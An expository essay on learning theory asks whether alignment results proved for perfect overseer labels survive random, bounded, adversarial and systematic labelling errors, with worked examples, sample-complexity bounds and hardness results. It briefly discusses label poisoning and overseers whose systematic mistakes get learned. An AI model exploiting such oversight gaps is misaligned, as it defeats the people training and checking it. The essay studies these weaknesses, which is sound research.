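# Does solving the noise-free version of an alignment problem carry over to the noisy one?

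## What it means to assume perfect labels

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what their designers and users intend. In much of current practice, people, or models standing in for them, rate a system's outputs, and training adjusts the system to get better ratings. The *overseer* is the person, group or model whose judgments are used in training. A *label* is one of those judgments, such as "good" or "bad" for a chatbot's answer.

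Some alignment research assumes an overseer whose labels are all correct and leaves error for later, even though real overseers make mistakes. The proposal known as eliciting latent knowledge, which concerns how to get a model to report what it knows, takes this approach. Suppose someone proves that a training method produces a safe system as long as the overseer never makes a mistake. Does the proof help anyone whose overseer does make mistakes?

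*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, raises nearly this worry about debate, a training method in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human supplies judgments. A procedure may be safe with an error-free human, or perhaps with one whose errors are only random, but unsafe in practice because real people make too many errors. This is a practical problem for some tasks. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) considers AI agents that do alignment research, and argues that human approval does not indicate correctness on the vaguer, hard-to-supervise parts of that work.

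Researchers in learning theory, the mathematical study of learning from examples, have taken the same approach for some forty years, first proving results for correct labels and then checking which ones still hold when some labels are wrong. Understanding these results requires some vocabulary, because "noise-free" can refer to several different assumptions.

### Rules, classes and error rates

*The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) introduces the standard framework, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984, using the example of a child with a picture book. An adult tells the child whether each picture shows a dog, and the child then has to recognise dogs in new pictures. In the basic model, the adult is always right. The example becomes a simple model of training on ratings if the pictures are replaced by an AI system's answers,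 the adult by the overseer, and the child by a program (the learner).

Answers *x* arrive from some probability distribution *D* that the learner does not know. A true rule *c* gives each answer its correct verdict, 1 for good and 0 for bad. After seeing a sample of rated answers the learner outputs a rule *h* of its own. The *error rate* of *h* is the probability that it gets a fresh answer wrong:

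error(*h*) = Pr[*h*(*x*) ≠ *c*(*x*)], with *x* drawn from *D*.

Valiant's criterion, "probably approximately correct", requires this number to fall below a small ε with high probability. It cannot require certainty, because an unlucky sample can always mislead the learner.

The *hypothesis class* is the set of rules the learner may choose from, or the set its performance is measured against. One example is "all rules that check some combination of these twenty properties of an answer". A learner has to prefer some rules over others because, as UK AISI's research agenda *Learning Theory* points out, infinitely many functions can match the same training data and differ on other inputs.

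Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, distinguishes the error rate just defined, which compares a rule with the truth, from the *disagreement rate*, which compares the rule with the labels the learner received. The two rates are equal when the labels are perfect, but they differ when the overseer makes mistakes, and the learner can then estimate only the disagreement rate from its data.

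In the *realizable setting*, some rule in the hypothesis class fits the data without error. The *agnostic setting* drops that assumption, so a learner can only aim to do nearly as well as the best rule in the class. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) stress in *Understanding Machine Learning* that success is then relative to that rule. If the best rule disagrees with 12% of the labels, a learner that disagrees with 13% is within one percentage point of it. Both figures are measured against the labels as given, including the wrong ones, so an agnostic guarantee gives no assurance about how far those labels are from the truth.

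### The kinds of error

*Random noise* is the mildest departure from perfect labels. Chance flips each label independently, with the same fixed probability below one half. A rater whose finger slips on one answer in ten, whatever the answer, produces random noise at a rate of 10%. (At one half the labels would be coin tosses and carry no information.)

*Bounded noise*, also called Massart noise, allows the probability of a wrong label to vary from input to input, as long as it stays under a fixed limit below one half. A rater might mislabel 2% of arithmetic answers and 35% of legal ones. Diochnos motivates the model similarly, noting that human experts find some cases harder than others. *Classification Under Misspecification* (2020) offers a second reading, in which an adversary controls a randomly selected share of the examples and decides what to do with each.

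*Adversarial noise* removes that protection by allowing a limited share of the labels to be wrong in whatever pattern is worst for the learner. For example, someone who can alter 5% of the ratings might alter only ratings of the answers that separate honesty from flattery. Diochnos classes this as a poisoning attack and reserves "noise" for cases where the adversary cannot select its targets, while *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2020) describes the agnostic setting as one in which an adversary corrupts an arbitrary share of the labels below one half. The model can apply even when nobody is malicious, because it makes no assumption about where the errors fall.

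*Systematic error* follows a pattern in the inputs, so a learner can predict and copy it. For example, a rater might approve every answer that has impressive references without ever opening them. A guarantee against 10% adversarial noise covers this rater if the mistakes make up no more than 10% of the labels, because it holds for even the worst pattern of mistakes. A guarantee against bounded noise doesn't cover this rater, because the chance of error on answers with false references is close to one, far above the limit that bounded noise allows.

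A *persistent error* recurs when someone asks the same question again. A rater who wrongly believes that two drugs are safe together will approve the same bad answer each time. Taking the majority of three ratings reduces a 10% error rate to 2.8% if the errors are independent, but leaves it at 10% if they come from settled false beliefs. The UK AISI post concludes that a debate procedure can overcome noise by sampling the human enough times, but has to ask *different* questions to get around systematic errors.

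Errors are often both persistent and systematic, but these are separate properties. Someone with unrelated false beliefs makes persistent errors that give a learner little pattern to copy. If a training set contains each question only once, these errors can look just like random noise.

### One thousand rated answers

A small calculation shows how much the pattern matters. An overseer rates 1,000 answers and gets 100 labels wrong. The learner picks the rule in its class that disagrees with the fewest labels, and the class includes the true rule.

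If the 100 errors are scattered at random, the true rule disagrees with exactly those 100 labels. A rival rule that misjudges 100 answers will, on average, make 90 of its mistakes on correctly labelled answers, and these count as disagreements. The other 10 fall on mislabelled answers, where the rival agrees with the label because only two verdicts are possible. Of the 900 answers that the rival judges correctly, about 90 are mislabelled, which adds 90 more disagreements. The rival ends up with about 180 disagreements and the true rule with 100, so the learner picks the true rule. With perfect labels, the rival would have had 100 disagreements and the true rule none, so the noise has narrowed the margin from 100 to 80 without changing the order. Diochnos gives the general version of this count, which holds on average for any rival and any rate of random noise below one half. In a small sample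 with a very large class of rules, some rival may still come out ahead by chance.

Now suppose that all 100 errors are of one kind. The overseer marks 100 answers good when they are bad because they contain false citations, and labels the other 900 correctly. The true rule still disagrees with 100 labels, but a rule that treats false citations as genuine disagrees with none. The learner picks that rule, which is wrong on 10% of the answers. With ten times as many ratings from the same overseer, the true rule would disagree with 1,000 labels and the wrong rule still with none, so the data would favor the wrong rule even more strongly.

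| Where the wrong labels fall | Wrong labels | Disagreements of the true rule | Disagreements of the rival | Rule the learner picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered at random | 100 | 100 | about 180 | true rule |
| On every answer with false citations | 100 | 100 | 0 | rival |
| On 60 of the 100 answers with false citations | 60 | 60 | 40 | rival |
| On 30 of the 100 answers with false citations | 30 | 30 | 70 | true rule |

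In the last two rows, the overseer catches some of the false citations. Sixty concentrated errors do more harm than a hundred scattered ones, so the overall share of wrong labels is a poor guide to the damage. The outcome in this example depends on whether the overseer is wrong more often than right on the answers where the two rules differ.

Whether the learner has failed in the second row depends on the goal. By the agnostic standard it has succeeded, since no rule could fit the labels better. Diochnos uses a stricter definition of learning under noise, in which the training labels come from a faulty source but the learner's rule must have a low error rate against the truth. For alignment, the stricter goal matters.

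### Correct labels and a rule that fits them

In the false-citation case, a tenth of the labels are wrong, but some rule in the class still fits the data without error, so the data are realizable. Perfect labels and realizability are different assumptions, and either can hold without the other.

| | Some rule in the class fits every label | No rule in the class fits every label |
|---|---|---|
| **All labels correct** | the textbook starting point | the learner sees only an answer's length and tone |
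| **Some labels wrong** | the overseer approves all false citations | the overseer's finger slips at random |

Ben-David and Urner (2014) study the top right cell in *The sample complexity of agnostic learning under deterministic labels*. A fixed rule determines every label without noise, but the rule need not belong to the learner's class. They think this is a reasonable model of data with a huge number of features, where the full description of an input nearly determines its label. When features are removed, the same data start to look noisy. In Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's example, two papayas of the same colour and softness may taste different, and a learner that records only colour and softness cannot distinguish this from a taster's mistake.

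*Misspecification* is the gap between the true process and the best description of it that the learner's model allows. The gap comes from the model's limitations, so it would remain even if the overseer never made a mistake.

The two assumptions appear together mostly because the classical definition includes both. Under that definition, a target rule exists, belongs to a known class, and labels the data perfectly. Dropping the definition drops all three conditions. Vaughan's lecture notes, *The Agnostic Setting* (2011), motivate the change with random flips of the label, then with a perfect target outside the class, and then with labels so random that no function comes close to them. The agnostic setting covers all of these cases, so a result about moving to it from the realizable setting is not specifically about fallible overseers. Diochnos uses a narrower setting for most of the survey,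 keeping the true rule inside the class and corrupting only the labels.

The distinction also applies to alignment. In its agenda, UK AISI lists a misspecified reward signal and a failure of human oversight as separate ways alignment can fail. Elsewhere in the agenda, it asks for guarantees that hold when the true environment lies outside the hypothesis class, and better raters would not provide those guarantees.

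### Three meanings of "it transfers"

The claim that a noise-free result transfers to the noisy setting may mean any of three things. The weakest is that the problem stays learnable, meaning that some method, given enough data, still finds a good rule. A stronger version is that learning takes a similar number of labels, amount of computing time or number of questions to the overseer. The claim may also mean that the same algorithm still works without changes. Learnability may be enough for someone deciding whether a research problem is hopeless, but a laboratory that wants to run a method designed for a perfect overseer needs to know whether that method still works and how much data, computing time and oversight it requires.

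A result can pass one of these tests and fail another. Hopkins, Kane and colleagues (2023), in *Realizable Learning is All You Need*, show that learnability carries over from the realizable to the agnostic setting across a wide range of models. They also point out that an efficient algorithm for the realizable setting doesn't guarantee one for the agnostic setting. Halfspaces, rules that compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold, can be learned efficiently in the realizable setting, but finding a near-best halfspace in the agnostic setting is NP-hard. No efficient method for this exists unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

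Label noise can also make an algorithm fail on a problem that can still be learned efficiently. Diochnos discusses an algorithm that learns conjunctions, which are rules of the form "good if and only if all of these conditions hold". Applied to rated answers, it would start with a long list of candidate requirements and remove each one that any answer labelled good fails to meet. This works when the labels are perfect, because a good answer meets every real requirement. But if random noise causes even one bad answer to be labelled good, the algorithm can remove "the citations are genuine" from the list, and it never restores a requirement it has removed.

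To handle random errors, the algorithm can be modified to delete a requirement based on how often answers that fail it are labeled "good", rather than on a single label. If the overseer flips 10% of labels at random, about 10% of the answers that fail a genuine requirement will be labeled "good". For a needless requirement the share will be higher, about half if half of the answers that fail it are in fact good. The modified algorithm needs a large sample to estimate these frequencies, but it still runs efficiently. Counting does not help against the overseer who approves every false citation, because all the answers that fail the citation requirement are then labeled "good" and the algorithm deletes the requirement with high statistical confidence.

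## Theorems on how much data is needed

The simplest thing to measure is how many labels a learner needs. Suppose it must pick one of a million candidate rules for rating answers. If the labels are perfect and the true rule is among the million, it needs about 1,700 labels. Without those assumptions, the standard bound is about 350,000 labels, and its guarantee is weaker.

### Picking one rule from a million

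With perfect labels and the true rule in the class, the learner can cross off every rule that disagrees with even one label. This goes wrong only if a bad rule survives, meaning one with an error rate above ε. Each random answer exposes a bad rule with probability greater than ε, so the rule survives *m* answers with probability at most (1 − ε)^*m*, which is less than e^(−ε*m*). The class contains |*H*| rules, so the chance that any bad one survives is at most |*H*| times that. If this has to stay below a failure probability δ, it is enough that

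*m* ≥ (ln|*H*| + ln(1/δ)) / ε,

which is the bound that Krishnamurthy (2017) recalls in *Lecture 3*. For a million rules, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the numerator is 13.8 + 3.0, so about 1,700 labels are enough.

In the agnostic setting every rule may disagree with some labels, so crossing off could eliminate the whole class. The learner instead counts disagreements and takes the rule with the fewest. This works if every rule's observed rate of disagreement is within ε/2 of its long-run rate. The winner may then look better than it is by ε/2, and the best rule may look worse than it is by ε/2, so the winner is at most ε worse than the best. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that one observed rate strays by more than ε/2 to 2e^(−*m*ε²/2). Adding this up over the class gives

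*m* ≥ 2 ln(2|*H*|/δ) / ε²,

or about 350,000 labels for the same numbers.

Most of the difference comes from squaring ε. With perfect labels, one disagreement is enough to reject a rule. In the agnostic setting, the learner may have to distinguish a rule that disagrees with 30% of labels from one that disagrees with 31%. In a sample of 1,700, chance alone typically moves a 30% rate by about 1.1 percentage points. The size of the class matters much less: a trillion rules instead of a million would raise the figure for perfect labels only to about 3,100 and the agnostic figure only to about 630,000.

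The agnostic figure covers every way the labels could go wrong, and random noise requires far fewer labels. Suppose the true rule is in the class and the overseer flips 10% of labels at random. A rule with a 1% error rate differs from the true rule on 1% of answers, and on those answers correct labels outnumber wrong ones nine to one on average. It can fit the labels as well as the true rule does only if, by chance, at least half of the sampled labels on those answers are wrong. For a noise rate η, Chernoff's bound shows that ln(|*H*|/δ) / (ε(1 − 2√(η(1 − η)))) labels are enough, which is about 4,200 here.

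| Assumption | Labels that suffice | What the 1% limits |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect labels, true rule in the class | 1,700 | error against the truth |
| 10% random noise, true rule in the class | 4,200 | error against the truth |
| 40% random noise, true rule in the class | 83,000 | error against the truth |
| Agnostic | 350,000 | extra disagreement with the labels, compared with the best rule |

So if the overseer's mistakes really are random, assuming perfect labels first looks fairly harmless, at least as far as data is concerned.

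### VC dimension

Many useful classes are infinite, which makes ln|*H*| infinite too, so the *VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension* is used instead. *Regret-Oracle Complexity Tradeoffs in Agnostic Online Learning* (2026) defines it as the largest *n* for which the class shatters some set of *n* inputs, meaning that its rules produce all 2^*n* possible labellings of them.

Rules of the form "good if the quality score is at least *t*" have dimension 1, even though there are infinitely many thresholds. One answer can get either verdict, depending on *t*, but no threshold marks the lower-scoring of two answers good and the higher-scoring one bad. A class of a million rules has dimension at most 19, because shattering 20 inputs takes 2^20 rules, slightly more than a million.

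For a class of dimension *d*, the number of labels needed is at most on the order of (*d* ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)) / ε in the realizable setting. In the agnostic setting, the denominator is ε² instead of ε. If the dimension is infinite, no learner succeeds in either setting, because however many labels it gets, some shattered set is many times larger, and the labels it has seen from that set carry no information about the remaining ones. So a class of rules with two verdicts is learnable with noise exactly when it is learnable without noise.

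Hopkins and colleagues count this result among the most surprising in learning theory, but they find the classical proof too indirect. It ties both settings to *uniform convergence*, the property that in a large enough sample the observed error rates of all rules are simultaneously close to their long-run rates. Some learnable problems lack this property. In an example they take from Benedek and Itai, inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, and the class contains "always good" along with every rule that calls only finitely many numbers good. One correct label is enough to learn here, because a finite set has probability zero. The learner answers "always good" if the label is "good" and "always bad" otherwise. Yet if every label is "good", the rule that calls only the numbers in the sample good also fits perfectly, and it is wrong almost everywhere else.

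The match between the two settings also holds if the number of labels may depend on the distribution of inputs. Without noise, classes then fall into three groups, in which the error shrinks exponentially with the number of labels *n*, like 1/*n*, or arbitrarily slowly. *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (2026) finds the same three groups in the agnostic setting, but there the error shrinks near-exponentially in the first group and slightly faster than 1/√*n* in the second.

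### Turning a noise-free learner into an agnostic one

Hopkins and colleagues give a direct argument that avoids uniform convergence over the class. They take any learner that works with perfect labels and use it, unchanged, as a component of an agnostic learner:

1. Draw a set of answers without labels, as many as the noise-free learner needs to reach an error rate of ε/2.
2. List every labelling of those answers that some rule in the class would produce. Run the noise-free learner on each labelling and keep every rule it outputs.
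3. Draw a set of answers with the overseer's labels, and return the kept rule that disagrees with the fewest of them.

To see why this works, let *h*\* be the rule in the class that disagrees least with the overseer. Nobody knows which rule that is, but the list includes every rule's labelling of the first set, so it includes the labelling by *h*\*. When the noise-free learner runs on that labelling, it gets the data it was designed for, random answers labelled without error by a rule in its class. With high probability, its output then differs from *h*\* on at most ε/2 of answers, so it disagrees with the overseer at most ε/2 more often than *h*\* does. Step 3 is then the finite-class problem again, with the kept rules as the class.

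The overseer's faulty labels are used only to choose among finished candidates, so they never reach the noise-free learner. The list has to contain a close match only for *h*\*, not for every rule in the class at once, and *h*\* does not depend on which answers the first step draws.

The reduction needs few labels. If the noise-free learner needs *n* examples, the list has at most 2^*n* entries. The finite-class bound depends only on the logarithm of that number, so the labelled sample is on the order of (*n* + ln(1/δ)) / ε².

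This method can take too much computation to run in practice. For a class of VC dimension 10 and 1,000 unlabelled answers, the standard bound on the number of labellings is about 2 × 10^24. Choosing among that many candidates takes only three to four times as many labels as choosing among a million, but the noise-free learner might have to run 10^24 times. A version that ran fast for every class would contradict the hardness of agnostic learning for halfspaces.

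The proof needs little more than a working noise-free learner, so Hopkins and colleagues can adapt it to learners that work only for certain distributions of inputs, to regression (predicting numbers), and to robust learning, where an adversary may slightly alter inputs after training. For robust learning, step 2 runs on every subset of the unlabelled answers, because some of them may be unusable. The same change handles *malicious noise*, in which an adversary replaces a share of the training examples, including their inputs.

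Differential privacy, the requirement that changing one person's data barely affects the output, is harder. The candidates in step 2 depend on individual unlabelled answers, so Hopkins and colleagues get only a semi-private version, in which those answers are public. Bun, Gaboardi and colleagues (2023), in *Stability is Stable*, get around this by first converting the private learner into a *replicable* one, which usually returns the same output on a fresh sample if its random choices stay the same. They then apply the reduction and convert the result back. The first conversion can roughly square the amount of data needed, while the second adds much less. *Private Realizable-to-Agnostic Transformation with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* (2025) brings the extra data needed to go from realizable to agnostic private learning close to the minimum.

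### Predicting one answer at a time

These results all assume that answers are drawn at random. In online learning, answers arrive one at a time, an adversary may choose them, and the learner must predict each answer's label before seeing it. Researchers count the learner's mistakes because there is no distribution to define an error rate.

Thresholds were easy to learn before, but can now be impossible to learn. An adversary can always present the midpoint of the range still in doubt and declare the learner's prediction wrong. This can go on forever if scores are real numbers, but with a million possible thresholds it has to stop after 19 mistakes.

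The *Littlestone dimension* measures how long an adversary can keep forcing mistakes. It is defined using complete binary trees with an input at each branching point and a branch for each verdict. The dimension is the depth of the deepest such tree in which every path from top to bottom fits some rule in the class. As *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction* (2020) recounts, Littlestone proved that when some rule in the class fits all the labels, the lowest limit on mistakes that a learner can guarantee equals this dimension.

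When no rule in the class fits the data, even the best one may keep making mistakes, so the measure becomes *regret*, the learner's mistakes minus those of the best rule in the class. *Agnostic Online Learning* (Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz, 2009) extended Littlestone's theory to this case. A class is again learnable exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite, and *Multiclass Online Learning and Uniform Convergence* (2023) proves the same for any number of possible labels.

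Noise again worsens the rate. With two possible labels, *List Online Classification* (2023) bounds the number of extra mistakes at √(*dT* ln(*T*/*d*)), up to a constant factor, for dimension *d* and *T* rounds. Leaving out the constant, the bound for a million thresholds (*d* = 19) allows about 4,000 extra mistakes over 100,000 rounds and 50,000 over ten million. The extra mistakes per round shrink toward zero, but their total keeps growing, whereas with perfect labels it would never exceed 19.

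The agnostic method resembles the reduction above. It simulates Littlestone's noise-free learner on many possible sequences and takes a weighted vote among the simulations. Littlestone's learner doesn't work on its own because it is deterministic, so an adversary can work out each prediction in advance and contradict it. If the class contains only the rules "always good" and "always bad", the learner is then wrong in all *T* rounds, while the better rule is wrong in at most half of them. Learnability carries over from the noise-free setting, but an agnostic online learner has to randomize, so it can't use the noise-free algorithm unchanged.

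Even learnability can fail to transfer if the learner has to be a computer program. *Computable universal online learning* (2025) shows that for some classes, a program can learn online when some rule in the class fits the labels, but no program can learn agnostically, where the labels need not fit any rule. Learning in the noise-free case means making finitely many mistakes, with no limit fixed in advance. The standard way to convert a noise-free learner into an agnostic one runs it on labels that no rule fits, and on those the program may run forever.

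### Problems that noise makes unlearnable

Hopkins and colleagues give a simple counterexample in regression. Each of their rules outputs 0 or 1 plus a fraction whose digits encode the entire rule, so a single perfect label identifies it. A tiny error in the labels can destroy this code, and without it the class is too rich to learn from any amount of data. They also prove that this is essentially the only obstacle for a broad range of error measures, because any class that stays learnable after its outputs are rounded is also agnostically learnable.

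A similar trick works in distribution learning, where the learner sees random samples without labels and has to describe the distribution they came from. The learner succeeds if its description is close to the true distribution in *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. Realizable learnability implies agnostic learnability for rules with two verdicts, but Ben-David, Bie and colleagues (2024) proved in *Distribution Learnability and Robustness* that it does not in distribution learning.

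Their construction gives each distribution a point that no other distribution has, which identifies it. For example, a distribution might put 90% of its probability on a point that all the distributions share, 9.9% evenly on some finite set of numbers, and 0.1% on its identifying point. With clean data, the learner waits for the identifying point, which appears within 3,000 samples about 95% of the time, and then knows the distribution exactly. Without that point, the finite set could be any finite set of numbers, and no fixed number of samples is enough to get reliably within about 1.2 percentage points of the answer. Altering 0.1% of the probability therefore causes an error about twelve times as large, and other distributions in the class make that ratio arbitrarily large.

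Adding data does much less harm than removing it. If the corruption only mixes in samples from elsewhere, every learnable class of distributions stays learnable, with an error of at most about twice the fraction of added samples. The proof, which resembles the earlier reduction, runs the noise-free learner on every large subset of the sample and then chooses among the outputs. At least one of these subsets contains no added samples.

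This assumes that the adversary commits to the additions before anyone draws the sample. Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025), in *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, constructed a problem in which an adversary who sees the sample first can defeat every learner just by adding points. The adversary adds the points that a deleting adversary would have removed from some other distribution's sample, so the two samples look alike. They call the problem "somewhat contrived", and the result depends on the domain being infinite. If only finitely many outcomes are possible, earlier work that they cite shows how to turn a learner that withstands the adversary who commits first into one that withstands the adversary who sees the sample, though the new learner needs a larger sample.

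Each of these cases depends on a code that no real data set contains. A result from November 2026 is harder to dismiss as artificial. In *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) study tasks such as proving a theorem, where several answers are correct but a training example shows only one. They point out that supervised fine-tuning uses this kind of data, since it trains a model on one correct output per prompt.

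Their counterexample needs one prompt and three possible answers, A, B and C. Each rule in the class accepts two answers and rejects the third. If one of these rules is right, the learner can repeat an answer it has seen and never err. In the agnostic setting, what counts as correct may vary from one occasion to the next. Suppose that B and C are both correct two thirds of the time, and only A is correct the other third. If the demonstrator picks evenly between B and C when both are correct, each of the three answers appears a third of the time. The frequencies would be the same if B or C took A's place, so the learner cannot tell from any number of demonstrations which answer is the one that is correct alone. That answer is wrong two thirds of the time, and each of the others is wrong one third of the time. In at least one of the three cases, the learner's expected error is therefore 4/9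 or more, while the benchmark, the error of the best rule in the class, is 1/3.

The gap between realizable and agnostic learnability comes from the form of the feedback. Hanneke and colleagues show that the two coincide again if the training data list every correct answer. With finitely many possible answers, they also coincide if the learner proposes an answer and is told only whether it is correct. So whether a noise-free result carries over can depend on whether the overseer demonstrates answers or grades them.

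### Agreement with the labels

When agnostic learning succeeds, its guarantee concerns the labels as given. Servedio notes that one can view the agnostic setting as adversarial noise on a fixed share of examples, which lets us work out what the guarantee implies about the truth.

Suppose a share η of the labels is wrong and the true rule is in the class. The true rule differs from the labels on exactly that share, so the best rule in the class differs on at most η, and the learner's rule, which is within ε of the best, differs on at most η + ε. The learner's rule can be wrong only where it differs from the label or the label is wrong, so its true error rate is at most 2η + ε.

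With 10% wrong labels and ε = 1%, that allows an error rate of 21%. Errors of about this size can occur. For example, an overseer might be reliable except on one kind of answer, which makes up 20% of the total, and get half of those wrong with no pattern the class can pick up. A rule that reverses the truth on all answers of that kind is wrong on 20% of the total, but it disagrees with the labels no more often than the true rule does. With the overseer who approves every false citation, the learner's error is 10%, the same as the share of wrong labels.

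More labels from the same overseer reduce only ε. Increasing the number of labels from 350,000 to 35 million lowers ε from 1% to 0.1% but does not change 2η. Estimating η requires another source, such as a second overseer who opens the citations.

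## Theorems on how much computation is needed

Having enough labels to identify a rule is of little use if no program can find the rule in a reasonable time. Computer scientists call an algorithm *efficient* if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size (polynomial time). Random noise adds fairly little to the number of labels a learner needs, but it can turn a problem that has an efficient algorithm into one with no known efficient algorithm.

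### One wrong label in a system of equations

Suppose each answer has three yes-or-no features (bits). Under the true rule, an answer is good (1) if the sum of a secret subset of its bits is odd. Such rules are called *parity functions*. No human rater judges answers this way, but learning a parity function is the standard example of a problem that noise makes much harder.

Let the secret subset be the first and third bits. The learner has to find three unknowns, *c*₁, *c*₂ and *c*₃, each equal to 1 if that feature counts and 0 if it doesn't. Sums are modulo 2, so 1 + 1 = 0. Three labelled answers give three equations:

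| Features | Correct label | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | *c*₁ + *c*₂ = 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | *c*₂ + *c*₃ = 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | *c*₁ + *c*₂ + *c*₃ = 0 |

Adding the first equation to the third cancels *c*₁ and *c*₂ and leaves *c*₃ = 1. The second equation then gives *c*₂ = 0, and the first gives *c*₁ = 1. This method, Gaussian elimination, takes about *n*³ steps for *n* features, so it is practical even for a thousand features.

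If the first label is flipped to 0, the same steps give *c*₃ = 0, *c*₂ = 1 and *c*₁ = 1, so the learner concludes that the first and second bits count. That rule is wrong on the half of inputs where the second and third bits differ. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a learner that gets even one unknown wrong does no better than guessing at random.

Elimination spreads errors because it adds labels together. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, show that if random noise flips each label with probability η, the sum of *s* labels is correct with probability

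1/2 + (1 − 2η)^*s* / 2.

At 10% noise, the probability that the combined label is correct is 90% for one label, 76% for three, and 50.0007% for fifty. Elimination combines about fifty labels when there are 100 features.

About 360 noisy labels are still enough to identify the true parity function on 100 features, by the bound for random noise in the previous section. This is because every other parity function is wrong on half of all inputs. But finding the true one by counting each function's disagreements with the labels means checking about 10^30 functions.

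Blum and colleagues found a faster method that uses many more labels. For 100 features, it could work like this:

1. Split the 100 bits into five blocks of 20, and draw about five million labelled answers.
2. Group the answers by their last block. Within each group, add one answer to all the others and discard it, which sets that block to zero in the rest.
3. Do the same for the next three blocks. Each remaining string of bits is now zero outside the first block, and is the sum of only 16 original answers.
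4. Look for the string 1, 0, 0, …, 0, which turns up about 63% of the time. The sum of its 16 labels equals *c*₁ with probability 51.4%.

Repeating this about 30,000 times with fresh labels and taking a majority vote recovers *c*₁ reliably, and shifting the positions of the bits recovers the others. This takes roughly 160 billion labels instead of 360, but far less work than checking 10^30 rules. In general, both the time and the number of labels are 2^O(*n*/log *n*), only slightly better than exponential.

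No efficient algorithm is known for learning parity with noise. Blum and colleagues point out that it is closely related to decoding random linear codes, a classic problem in coding theory, and cryptographers have built public-key encryption on the assumption that closely related problems are hard. Many cryptosystems use a relative called *learning with errors* (LWE), in which the sums are modulo a larger number and each label is off by a small random amount. Tiegel (2022) notes in *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems* that anyone who could solve typical cases of LWE could also solve the hardest cases of standard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, whereas parity with noise has no comparable backing from a standard assumption. The main reason to think parity with noise is hard is therefore that attempts to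 solve it have failed.

### Algorithms that use only averages

Michael Kearns's *statistical query model* describes a large family of algorithms that still work under random noise. In this model, the learner can only request the probability that a random, correctly labelled example has some property, and never sees individual labels. The answer is accurate to within a chosen tolerance τ. When the labels are perfect, averaging over about 1/τ² examples gives an estimate this accurate.

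With random noise, the learner can correct the average. Suppose a share *p* of the answers without references are truly good, and the overseer flips each label with probability η. The share labelled good is then

*q* = (1 − η)*p* + η(1 − *p*), so *p* = (*q* − η) / (1 − 2η).

If the overseer flips 10% of labels and calls 42% of these answers good, the true share of good answers is 40%. Correcting for the flips magnifies any sampling error in the observed share *q*, so at a flip rate of η the learner needs 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many labels to get the same precision. That factor is 1.6 at 10% noise and 25 at 40%. A learner that doesn't know η can try a range of values and keep the resulting rule that disagrees least with fresh labels.

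Any efficient algorithm that uses only such averages therefore has an efficient version for random noise. One example is the modified algorithm for conjunctions described earlier, which deletes requirements based on frequencies. According to Blum and colleagues, researchers knew only a few provably noise-tolerant algorithms before Kearns introduced the model, and then found that many existing algorithms fit it.

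Gaussian elimination cannot work from averages, because it relies on individual labels being right. No other method can learn parity efficiently from averages either. If the label is the parity of the first and third bits, it matches each of them half the time. Only the combination of the two is informative, and with *n* features there are 2^*n* combinations to try. The proof that statistical queries cannot do noticeably better than guessing here needs no unproved assumption.

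Using only averages is sufficient for an algorithm to tolerate random noise, but it isn't necessary. Blum and colleagues' algorithm learns parity functions from noisy examples in polynomial time if the function depends only on about the first log *n* · log log *n* bits. This was the first known problem that an efficient algorithm can solve despite random noise but that no efficient algorithm can solve using only statistical queries.

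The correction also depends on the noise rate being the same for every answer. If the noise is only bounded, so that the overseer's chance of error can vary from answer to answer between zero and 10%, then a share of 42% labelled good is consistent with any true share from 36% to 47%, and more labels do not narrow that range.

### Halfspaces under each kind of noise

The difficulty of learning a halfspace, a classifier that compares a weighted sum with a threshold, depends on the kind of noise. When all the labels are correct, each label gives a linear inequality that the unknown weights must satisfy, and linear programming solves such systems efficiently. One flipped label can leave the inequalities with no solution.

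For random noise, Blum, Frieze, Kannan and Vempala found an efficient algorithm in 1996. Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos (2019) explain in *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* that the algorithm uses the link with statistical queries. So efficient learning carries over to random noise, though with a different algorithm.

**Adversarial noise.** In 2006, Feldman, Gopalan, Khot and Ponnuswami, and separately Guruswami and Raghavendra, showed that finding a halfspace that does noticeably better than guessing is NP-hard, even if some halfspace fits nearly all the labels. Their proofs apply only to learners that must output a halfspace, so a learner that may output any program could still succeed. In *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces*, Daniely (2015) thinks that ruling this out by assuming only that P ≠ NP would take a dramatic breakthrough.

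Daniely instead assumes that a noisy parity problem is hard. Each equation in a long list gives the parity of *K* out of *n* variables, and the task is to tell a random list from one in which some assignment satisfies nearly all the equations. If the assignment satisfied every equation, Gaussian elimination could tell the two apart. Under this assumption, no efficient learner of any kind can learn halfspaces noticeably better than by guessing, even when the best halfspace disagrees with only an arbitrarily small fixed share of the labels. The best efficient algorithm that Daniely cites works only when that share is below about log(*n*)/*n*, which is under 1% for a thousand features.

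Tiegel reaches a similar conclusion by assuming that certain lattice problems are hard. The proof uses a cloud of points that follows a bell curve in every direction except a secret one. Along that direction, the points lie in thin, evenly spaced layers with alternating labels. Under the hardness assumption, no efficient algorithm can distinguish this cloud from one that follows a bell curve in every direction and has random labels, so none can predict the labels much better than chance. Someone who knew the secret direction could write a polynomial that changes sign between layers and correctly labels all but a few points far from the center. This polynomial is a halfspace if products of the original features are treated as features themselves.

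In this construction, the best halfspace agrees with nearly all the labels. It is either always right or always wrong on a given input, so the disagreements are systematic errors with no random component. A small amount of systematic error can therefore make an efficiently learnable problem intractable.

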